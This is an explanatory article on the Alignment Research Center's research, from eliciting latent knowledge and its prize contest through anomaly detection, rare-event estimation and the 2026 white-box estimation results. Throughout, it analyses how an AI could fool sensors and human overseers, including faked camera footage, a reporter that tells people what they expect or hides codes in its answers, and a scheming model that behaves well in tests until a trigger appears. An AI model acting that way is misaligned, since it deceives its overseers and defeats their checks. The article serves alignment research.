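Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and led its alignment research. TIME calls him one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He left at the end of January 2021 and announced ARC that April. He was working alone at the time and hoped to build a small team of theorists. He thought there was a good chance that the work would greatly improve alignment within a few years, and that leading AI companies would use the results.

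ARC cost little compared with the other programmes. By July 2022 it had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Christiano later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he returned to OpenAI as a director in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

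### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system does it:

1. A model called the predictor looks at the camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good they look.
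3. Developers train another model to imitate those judgements.
4. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

This system chooses plans whose predicted videos look good to people. One plan might trap the thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The two predicted videos could look identical, so people would rate them equally. But to predict the second video, the predictor must have taken into account that the camera would be showing a picture. This knowledge is latent, meaning the predictor uses it but the video doesn't reveal it.

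The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and his co-authors thought this was sensible but not enough, because a sufficiently capable system might fool every camera. They also disliked the idea of people adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from their own AI.

ARC proposed instead to attach a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter that answers honestly. Training the reporter must add only a little to the computing power needed to build the system, since developers might otherwise leave it out.

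### Two reporters with the same score

An obvious first step is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people watching can spot any tampering and label each case correctly. The developers then hope the reporter will stay honest in cases people can't follow.

To examine this plan, ARC assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The two networks may describe the same room very differently. The human might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack", while the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

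Two quite different reporters would then do equally well in training:

- The direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts the answer into human terms.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that answer.

People always label the easy cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They disagree only when the system finds a way of tampering that no person could spot. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabelled even a few training cases, the scores would favour the human simulator, because it would copy their mistakes.

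ARC counted a failure only when it was clear, meaning that the question concerned something concrete and the model understood it and knew that its answer was wrong. For example, if someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, a reporter is plainly wrong to explain the chair's unchanged appearance by saying nothing has happened to it. ARC set aside borderline cases, such as whether an object that an AI builds from scratch to resemble a strawberry is one. It thought handling clear cases might be enough for safety, because if AI keeps people safe, they can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves.

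### Propose and refute

Christiano had already described his method in *My research methodology*, and ARC turned it into a game for two players, though one person can play both parts. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy produces a bad reporter, and says what that reporter does. The builder can argue that this world is impossible or that training would still find the honest reporter. If the argument fails, the builder has to revise or drop the strategy.

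The builder can sometimes show that a counterexample is inconsistent. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, then noticed that no computer can run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the problem returned when he imagined a predictor that uses rough shortcuts for some things and is still unfamiliar to people, so he kept a weaker form of the counterexample.

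### Better training data

The builder's first proposals tried to include training cases in which the truth differs from what a human observer would believe. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then label the case truthfully. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and the observer thinks of only three others, a reporter that imitates the observer will get the case wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an ideally careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets the case right but still misses any trick that depends on physics unknown to people.

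The builder could next have AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that learning in a form people can understand may take far more computation than training a network to predict. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to build than one that only predicts its shape. If computation is limited, the predictor could still contain knowledge that people and their assistants lack.

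ARC also considered searching directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions. Such a model might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people couldn't use it to label anything. ARC eventually suspected that no improvement in the data would be enough, and that the training would have to take account of how the reporter works internally.

### Three penalties

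A developer can add a penalty for some undesirable feature of a model, so that training reduces

errors + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters make the same number of errors on the training data, so training should prefer whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

The builder proposes penalising complex reporters, meaning those that take a lot of information to specify. The direct translator should be shorter than the human simulator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, whereas the simulator has to contain a complete model of how people understand the world.

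The breaker makes the predictor bigger. Let *H* be the complexity of the human simulator and *D*(*n*) the complexity of the dictionary for a predictor of size *n*. The penalty works as long as *D*(*n*) is less than *H*. But *H* depends only on the human's model, so it stays fixed while *D*(*n*) may keep rising as the predictor grows. A predictor that represents the world as solid objects needs a short definition of "three people in the room". One that represents it as molecules needs a longer definition, and one that represents it as fields may need an even longer one. At some size the human simulator becomes simpler than the dictionary, and training selects it. ARC acknowledged that this example wasn't very realistic and that physics has only finite complexity, but thought other mismatches could have the same effect.

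The builder penalises reporters for computation time, because the human simulator must reason through the human's whole model to answer a single question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out.

A larger predictor causes problems here too, because if it has ten trillion variables and an answer depends on many of them, even looking up the answer is slow. But the direct translator keeps an advantage because it can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, whereas the human simulator must do its own. If the questions are hard enough, the simulator's reasoning should take more computation than the translator's lookup.

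The breaker answers that the training questions may never be harder for the human simulator than for the direct translator. Neither reporter could answer a question about the contents of a well-encrypted message, for instance, because nobody can quickly decode one. On ordinary questions, a human simulator that reasons quickly and fairly well could match the direct translator with less computation. ARC found this objection less decisive than the others because it couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that would make honesty the faster option. It left this for further research.

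One proposal penalises the reporter for depending on later steps of the predictor's computation. The predictor works out what happens in the vault before it works out what the camera will show, so the direct translator can stop at an earlier stage, while the human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last. The penalty counts all the computation the predictor did to produce whatever the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest variables and redo the rest itself.

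Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears an hour later. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can't do so until the predictor has computed the tear, which would show people that something was wrong.

The breaker changes the order of events so that a very competent robber first tampers with the camera to make it always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but people are already certain to believe it is safe. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will answer that the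 diamond is safe while the robber takes it.

The counterexamples are not equally strong. The one against complexity works only if the predictor's dictionary is longer than a full description of human understanding, and the one against computation time works only if the training questions are easy for a simulator. ARC also considered checking a reporter's answers for consistency, for example by comparing two nearly identical scenes in which tampering is obvious in only one. It suspected that a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent, but called its argument for this "very far from watertight".

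### The contest

In early 2022, ARC invited the public to propose solutions. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to survive every counterexample already published, or show that some of them couldn't occur together. Such a proposal earned $5,000. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either looked very promising or required a new idea to refute.

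The first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Karnofsky, who had encouraged others to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, would have won $15,000 if he hadn't sat on ARC's board. He had never written machine learning code and spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem. Newcomers could evidently catch up with ARC's published work quickly, which is encouraging for recruitment but also suggests that little work had yet been done on the problem.

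ARC received 197 proposals by the mid-February deadline. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 prize.

Many winners suggested giving the reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarding the reporter if the answers helped that AI, perhaps to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Honest answers contain information that a human observer lacks, so they should be more useful than answers that simulate what a human would say. But a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Some entrants therefore limited the possible answers and required them to be consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could still put its code into answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Forbidding irrelevant questions would stop that trick, but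 the video can't settle some relevant questions either, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. ARC admitted that this counterexample needed an extra pessimistic assumption, and gave these proposals prizes for that reason.

Sam Marks suggested penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video and people no longer see it being put up. The human simulator would abruptly switch its answer from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator would keep answering "stolen". ARC objected that a small change is hard to define. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes.

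Several entrants proposed starting with a weak predictor, for which honesty might be the simplest policy, and updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor improved. Many machine learning researchers share the hope that a model that is honest early in training may need only slight updates to remain so. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of predicting part of the world. The reporter must then learn a new way to translate that part, and simulating a human may be easier. The reporter could end up honest about some subjects and merely plausible about others, which would be hard to detect.

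ARC wrote that several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. The similarity might mean that there are few good ideas to find, but the entrants may also have converged because they had all read the same report, with its examples and list of strategies to improve on.

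The contest also tested the breaker's counterexamples less well than the builder's strategies. Outsiders proposed strategies, but ARC decided which counterexamples counted, and it admitted making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

### Is the worst case the right test?

A big advantage of the game is speed. ARC could discard a training strategy in an afternoon if someone thought of a good counterexample, whereas Redwood spent months collecting labels before it knew how well its filter worked. Theorists can also study problems that today's models are too weak to exhibit. ARC particularly wanted to do this because it feared there would be little time between the first clear experiments and the point when people urgently needed an answer.

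Many people who heard about the method thought Christiano had set himself an impossible task, since any algorithm will go badly wrong under *some* conditions. Others complained that real neural networks don't reason as neatly as a Bayes net. The method could therefore reject a strategy that would work on every system anyone builds. Even the simple plan of training on easy questions might succeed. ARC found it plausible that translating what the predictor knows is the most natural way to answer questions, but rejected the plan because nothing guarantees that this is so.

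Christiano replied that a strategy that works on human-level systems may stop working soon afterwards, with no time to develop another, so he wanted one that doesn't depend on how AI turns out. He also expected real networks to use some reasoning of the simple kinds he studied, alongside much else. He saw little reason to expect a method that fails on simple reasoning to succeed on a complicated mixture. Christiano and colleagues also argued that experimenters would still learn from a failed search what to measure and where to expect trouble.

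The argument from simple reasoning is persuasive about the basic plan, which gives no reason to prefer an honest reporter to a simulator, whatever the predictor looks like. It is less persuasive about the penalties, because several of their counterexamples depend on making the predictor as large as necessary. A complexity penalty might work well for predictors of the size developers actually build, and only experiments could establish whether it does. Christiano wanted people to work on theory and experiments at the same time. He thought there was about a 50% chance that theory would yield no big insight and only practical work would matter.

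After the contest, one reader made a more technical objection: many models fit any finite set of training data, so a solution has to rely on some fact about the models that training really produces. The reader argued that demanding a method that works for every conceivable model rules out the most promising approaches from the start. ARC's method does leave some room for such facts, because Christiano was willing to add an assumption about the world when a failure story turned out to be unrealistic. But the builder had to show that the story couldn't happen, which is much harder than showing that it is unlikely.

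ARC had been optimistic. Before the report, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. In December 2021 he put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. After the contest, when ARC had spent around nine months on the problem, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, put the chance of a full solution at about a third. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had found nothing like a fundamental obstacle.

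Xu added that ARC would probably not settle for an easier version of the problem until it found such an obstacle or had worked for a long time without tangible progress. ARC kept ELK as its goal and took as its main approach heuristic arguments, a way of estimating what a network will do without a full proof.

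## How did ARC's work move from latent knowledge to estimating what a network will do?

ARC changed its problem each time the old one turned out to depend on something nobody could define or test. In 2022 it stopped trying to train a "reporter" that would honestly say what a model knows, and began looking for the reasons behind a model's behaviour. That required a theory of explanation, and by 2025 ARC wanted a way to test its theory. It chose to test whether an algorithm could estimate a network's average output from its weights more accurately than by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. In 2026 ARC managed this for wide networks with random weights, but it hasn't managed it for trained networks. Its work on the original problem of finding out what a model knows is largely on hold.

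### The normal reason

In late 2022, after the prize contest, ARC proposed a method that looks at causes instead of answers, which it called mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the method has three steps:

1. Collect many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Explain why the model predicts this picture, in terms of the model's own calculations.
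3. When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, check whether the explanation still applies. If it doesn't, treat the case as suspicious.

Suppose the picture normally stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture still doesn't change, but that explanation no longer applies because the atoms moved. ARC thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond while the picture stayed the same for the normal reason. This approach doesn't require anyone to label the cases that people can't follow, which is where the earlier proposals had run into trouble.

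ARC hoped MAD would also catch a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. The model's honest and dishonest behaviour would use the same parts of the network, but ARC expected the mechanisms to differ enough for a detector to tell the two behaviours apart.

A program would also need a rule for deciding which reasons are normal. In ARC's simplest version, the developers pick a small number *ε* that they are confident is larger than the share of training cases involving tampering. Any set of reasons that explains at least a 1 − *ε* share of the training cases is a candidate for the complete set of good reasons. A new case passes only if every candidate set explains it.

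Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90% of the training cases, the system stops a robber in 9.99%, and tampering occurs in the other 0.01%. The developers set *ε* at 0.1%, so a candidate set must cover at least 99.9% of the cases. A set that leaves out tampering covers 99.99%, so it is a candidate. Because it can't explain a new case of tampering, the program flags that case. A set that leaves out stopped robbers covers only 90.01%, so it isn't a candidate, and the program doesn't flag a stopped robber.

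But if the training data contains almost no robberies, a candidate set can also leave out stopped robbers. The program will then flag a clever defence as readily as a theft. ARC recognised this problem from the start and suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A safe diamond would explain both readings, while a thief would have to fool each sensor separately, so a detector could look for the shared cause. ARC put this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

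### Explaining without proving

ARC admitted that it had no adequate notion of "explanation", and by late 2022 it was spending about a third of its research on finding one. Requiring a proof would be too strict. For example, if a predictor simulates the physics of a room, nobody is likely to prove from its weights that diamonds stay where people put them, even if there is a good reason why the model predicts this.

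ARC's substitute is the heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate that assumes independence unless a dependence has been shown, and that can be revised when one is found. Mathematicians have long used such arguments. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime about once in 430 times. The same calculation for larger and larger numbers suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it. The two numbers aren't actually independent, because if one is odd, so is the other, and odd numbers are more likely to be prime. Taking this into account raises the estimate and improves the argument.

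ARC wanted to treat a neural network the same way. An algorithm would start with the statistics of the inputs and estimate the statistics of each layer in turn. It would assume that quantities are unrelated until it is given an explanation of how they are connected, for example that two parts of the network use the same input.

ARC's hope that such explanations exist rests on what it calls the no-coincidence principle: if a network does something that a simple estimate makes very unlikely, there must be a structural reason that can be stated at moderate length. The history of mathematics gives the principle some support, but David Matolcsi, a former ARC theorist who wrote the main insider critique, found it dubious. He pointed to the Hadamard conjecture, a simple claim about square grids of plus and minus ones. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues couldn't find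 any simple argument for it. The principle therefore committed ARC to believing that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into defining explanations, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case happened because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. It called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because it had no simple reason to think the task was feasible. ARC was right to worry about this step but too optimistic about the other two. By early 2025, according to Matolcsi, it had deprioritised the general formal language for heuristic arguments, and it still has no working method for the check.

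### Failures too rare to sample

In 2024 ARC added a second use for explanations, low probability estimation (LPE), or estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in a sample. A practical reason was that researchers can tell whether an LPE answer is right. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a probability is mathematically well defined, whereas ELK involves asking a model about an informal concept such as "diamond".

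ARC also had a group called ARC Evals, which evaluated AI models and later left to become METR. It shared the organisation with the theorists for convenience. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) stresses that its work was completely separate, so METR's record has no bearing on whether the theory was any good.

In LPE, a second model called a catastrophe detector marks the main model's outputs as catastrophic or not, but it is too slow to check every output in real use. The task is to estimate how often it would flag an output on inputs drawn from some source. Redwood had faced the same difficulty with its filter.

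ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a simple example of how an explanation could help. The detector sounds the alarm only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Running the model until this happened once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who understood the structure could measure each condition separately and multiply the results, which ARC estimates would take about three million samples in all. That is enough for only about one hit per condition, so the answer would be crude. A hundred million samples per condition would reduce the error on each to around 10%, and that is still ten billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

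The saving holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause produced all three, they would always occur together, and the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model that plans its misbehaviour is likely to contain such a cause, so the explanation has to be good enough to reveal it.

ARC also saw a link to the vault. A skilled thief, or the AI itself, might tamper with the sensors so well that people would notice only once in a trillion attempts. If developers could estimate the tiny probability of noticeable tampering and train the model to reduce it, they might get a system that protects the sensors without ever having seen a sophisticated attack. Their tampering detector would only need to work sometimes.

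In ARC's first experiments, its approach did not beat importance sampling, a standard method that draws inputs from a source where the rare event is more common, then gives each one less weight to correct for the distortion. ARC's approach therefore had no practical advantage yet, but the result was weak evidence about what a better theory of explanation could do.

### Competing with sampling

ARC said its earlier work on estimation had no benchmark for judging whether a method was good enough. In 2025 it adopted random sampling as the benchmark. This method estimates a network's average output by running it on *N* random inputs and averaging the results. On average, the squared error of the estimate is the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that an estimate made from a network's structure can be at least as accurate as random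 sampling with the same amount of computation.

The full claim is that every type of network has an estimation algorithm that, given a suitable explanation, can match the accuracy of *N* samples in the time it takes to run the network about *N* times. Such an explanation exists for any setting of the weights and is roughly no longer than the weights themselves. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, which are too many to answer in advance.

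The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC admits it can't define. Roughly, the algorithm can't rely on the assumption that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. For example, a rough argument might suggest that a function with 1,048,576 possible inputs has an average output of 0, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic algorithm would change its estimate only for the 100 tested inputs, giving an average of 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. If the function always returns 1, the algorithm needs an explanation of why before it can give an average of 1.

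ARC has a good reason for this seemingly perverse choice. A model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test will pass any number of sampled tests, so sampling would suggest that it always behaves well. With a mechanistic algorithm, good behaviour in tests is evidence only about the cases checked. But the algorithm reveals almost nothing about a structured network until someone supplies the explanation, and finding that explanation, the hardest part of the 2022 plan, remains to be done.

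Another of ARC's examples shows how knowing a circuit's structure can save computation. The circuit takes 100 bits as input and returns 1 for about 49% of inputs, where a naive argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 samples. If an explanation points out that only the first ten bits affect the output, the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. The explanation doesn't include the 49% figure, because that figure is accidental.

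An explanation is useful to a developer only if they can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the MSP, in which a second algorithm follows the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking about as long as the training. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives another reason to follow training in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a finished network's workings were obscured like that, studying its weights would be hopeless, but someone who saw the structure form during training might still understand it.

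As ARC argues, doubling the cost of training would be a modest expense for avoiding a catastrophe, but developers would also have to cooperate from the beginning of training. Matolcsi wondered what ARC would do if a company no longer trained models from scratch and was only refining one it had built years before. He thought ARC might have to ask the company to start again.

### What ARC achieved in 2026

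During 2025, ARC found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on some mathematical problems. One of these problems was estimating how much of a high-dimensional sphere lies on the correct side of many randomly placed boundaries. ARC then moved on to neural networks.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is about estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), among the simplest neural networks, when its inputs follow a bell curve. Each layer of an MLP multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. ARC chose the weights at random and did not train the networks.

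ARC used cumulant propagation, which it had introduced in 2022 as an example of a heuristic argument. Cumulants are statistics such as the mean, the variance, the covariance between two quantities, and their equivalents for larger groups. When the inputs follow a bell curve, all their cumulants are known. The algorithm estimates the mean output without running the network on any input. It uses the input cumulants to estimate those of the first layer, uses those to estimate the second layer's, and continues to the output.

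Suppose each layer has *n* numbers and the target error is *ε*. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², because every run multiplies by tables with *n*² entries. ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², which is smaller by a factor of *n*. For a network of any fixed depth, it is therefore faster than sampling once the layers are wide enough, provided the required accuracy is high enough.

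ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers, each 256 numbers wide. Its best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning a factor of ten million, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Their advantage was larger for rare events. Drawing *N* samples gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in *N*, but with a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in *N* with an error below 30%.

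This is the strongest result to come out of ARC's theory. ARC had failed to beat importance sampling in 2024, but it now had a method that beat plain sampling both in theory and in experiments. ARC credits the new goal, because it found the details that made an old algorithm competitive only because it was trying to beat sampling.

The algorithm has major limits, though. It handles depth much less well than width, and it often takes longer than sampling on real hardware because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it. Most importantly, it relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, some of the complicated statistics it ignores may become important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Almost all of the safety value lies in that step, because a random network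 hasn't learned anything and so has no hidden behaviour to find.

### The open contest

ARC then invited the public to do better on the same task in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. The contest was run with the competition platform AIcrowd and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. It also wanted to see how much progress people could make by using AI models.

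The practice round used networks eight layers deep and 256 wide. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), which opened the main competition in June, raised the depth to 32. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by one of the participants, methods that pass cumulants or similar statistics from layer to layer were "closed as a competitor" on these networks. ARC's own method is one of these. This fits ARC's warning that its methods break down as networks get deeper, probably because each layer adds error to the next.

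The survey covers only methods that entrants had written up, and its author, jamesrahenry (2026), presents it as a minimum of what people know, so an unpublished entry may have done better. On 18 August, jamesrahenry reported that Phase 1 had closed after a final rescoring of the public results, but the results on the held-out networks had apparently not come out. The AI models may not have helped as much as ARC hoped. One entrant recalled that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had produced no significant improvements on its own.

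Phase 2 uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which should suit ARC's method better because its performance improves with width and worsens with depth. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives the closing date as 17 October 2026. By a rough count, the computing budgets in both phases allow 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, so entrants compete against fairly accurate estimates from sampling.

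The scores will test ARC's expectation better than its prizes for the best algorithmic idea, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling. That is sensible for a group looking for ideas, but a mechanistic winner wouldn't show that mechanistic methods are best. If sampling methods top the scores in both phases, ARC's expectation will look doubtful for networks of this size, though it could still hold for wider ones.

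### Matolcsi's critique

Matolcsi published three posts about ARC's agenda after leaving in January 2025. He believed the research might produce some useful technique but put the chance of the full plan working at roughly zero. He said his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. ARC recommended the posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network has picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people usually write it that way. The reasons lie in world history, outside the network, so anyone explaining the network has to take the fact as given. But then they could also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, which is the fact ARC wants to question. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts could be taken as given, and thought ARC kept postponing the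 problem because it had made no progress on it.

A limited budget made this harder. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but hasn't connected the two. An algorithm that looks for the deepest explanation might use up its budget rediscovering gravity, which the model never learned, before it reaches the part of the model that plans to deceive. The algorithm would have to explain about as much as the model has learned, and Matolcsi never found out what that meant in practice.

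Explanations that refer to goals cause a similar problem. People expect to find food in a shop because they trust the staff to stock the shelves, and any short explanation of a world with many agents will include reasons like this. But the explanation "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies equally well to an AI that guards the diamond and to one that steals it and fakes the footage.

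Matolcsi didn't think MAD could separate harmful surprises from harmless ones. If a robber attacked with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in training, the AI might build its own swarm and shoot them down. The diamond would stay in the vault, but not for the usual reason, so MAD could raise a false alarm. Matolcsi expected false alarms even over much smaller novelties, such as a new type of drill. His colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases, but nobody could settle the disagreement without an algorithm to test.

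ARC had suggested detecting tampering by deleting some of the actions taken, since half-finished tampering leaves inconsistent evidence. Deleting half of an honest guard's actions may make the diamond disappear from every camera, while deleting half of a tamperer's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty stand. But when a robber is also attacking the cameras, deleting half of the guard's actions leaves half of the cameras undefended, so the honest guard looks like a tamperer. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

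Matolcsi also questioned ARC's hope of catching a model that pretends to be good. ARC expected the model to have a different reason for its behaviour once it turned on people. Matolcsi replied that a schemer's reason never changes, because it always does whatever currently helps it gain power. Both descriptions are accurate but differ in how finely they divide up the reasons. Fine divisions catch the schemer but raise more false alarms than coarse ones, which miss it. ARC would need to show that some division in between works, but it has no algorithm for showing this.

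Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) starts from ARC's example of multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Messages with one of these faults may often have the others, so multiplying the three rates would give the wrong probability of misbehaviour. This correlation is a fact about people, so studying the network can reveal it only if the model has learned it.

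He also used an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody can compute those factors today, so the probability that any test data people construct will contain them is vanishingly small. An accurate estimate of the probability that the AI misbehaves would also be vanishingly small, and training against it would achieve nothing. Redwood had worried about much the same failure with its example of a future Bitcoin record. ARC agreed that it would need a more sophisticated version of LPE.

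ARC often answered such objections by saying that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. A scheming model presumably has some idea of how likely its signal to strike is to appear, and extracting that estimate would be enough. Matolcsi pointed out that getting a model to reveal something it knows and would rather hide is the ELK problem, which ARC had developed these methods to solve.

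### ARC's answers

An ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi in 2025 and agreed that many of the difficulties were real. The researcher thought the best case for the work was a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher first hoped to postpone the question of learned facts, but conceded after further discussion that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it.

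Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, gave a bolder answer. He said that when Matolcsi was writing, ARC did expect to treat some purely logical facts as inexplicable, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, and that this had worried him. ARC now holds that everything inside a purely computational system has an explanation, so it should be possible to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen hurts its chances, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. ARC takes only facts about outside data as given.

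ARC also stopped trying to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. It now looks for a single explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network, that helps to answer any typical question about it. The algorithm handles accidental details by spending more computing time on them. Within the network, this avoids the problem of wasting effort on gravity, but Christiano admits that ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to model.

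Winer explains why learning from samples is acceptable for data but not for the model. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has shaped the world's data this way. ARC can therefore use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, as long as it uses the weights to work out how the model responds. The argument is good for ordinary data but weaker for data that comes from other AI systems or from people trying to trigger a hidden behaviour. Winer acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data.

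These answers make ARC's position clearer and easier to refute, but they don't make the task any easier. Christiano said the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC will now try to explain every fact, so the remaining doubt for critics is whether anyone can do it.

Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which a network's structure has to be found and used. He also says nobody has stated the hope behind MAD as a precise conjecture or given serious evidence for it. He wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work" and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set MAD aside, and he lists it as an optional part of the plan. His statement confirms Matolcsi's complaint that there was no algorithm to argue about, and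 it deserves particular weight because he works at ARC and believes in its agenda.

### A shared core or a different problem?

ARC has arguably converged on something all its problems need, which is an explanation of a network's behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) requires an explanation of normal behaviour, low probability estimation (LPE) requires one that covers rare behaviour, and the matching sampling principle (MSP) sets a standard for judging both. The 2026 algorithm grew out of one that ARC published in 2022, so the change of goal improved the earlier work without replacing it. Each change also replaced a vague question, such as whether a reason was "normal", with one whose answer could be checked, such as whether an estimate beats sampling.

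ELK was hard because people might be unable to tell whether the diamond was safe, whereas LPE assumes a detector that can tell, at least occasionally. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could fool the detector, and that this is a separate obstacle from estimating rare events. It believes its agenda can eventually deal with both, but the MSP addresses only the estimation of rare events. The other obstacle is very close to the problem ARC set in 2021. ARC never announced a fundamental obstacle to solving ELK in full, but it now works on a part of the problem where it can measure progress.

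That is a reasonable way to do research, and it would be unfair to call it drift just because the work looks different. It would become drift if ARC kept improving on the measurable part and never returned to the rest. Beating sampling on more kinds of random network wouldn't settle whether ARC had drifted, because deception would be in learned structure, which random networks lack.

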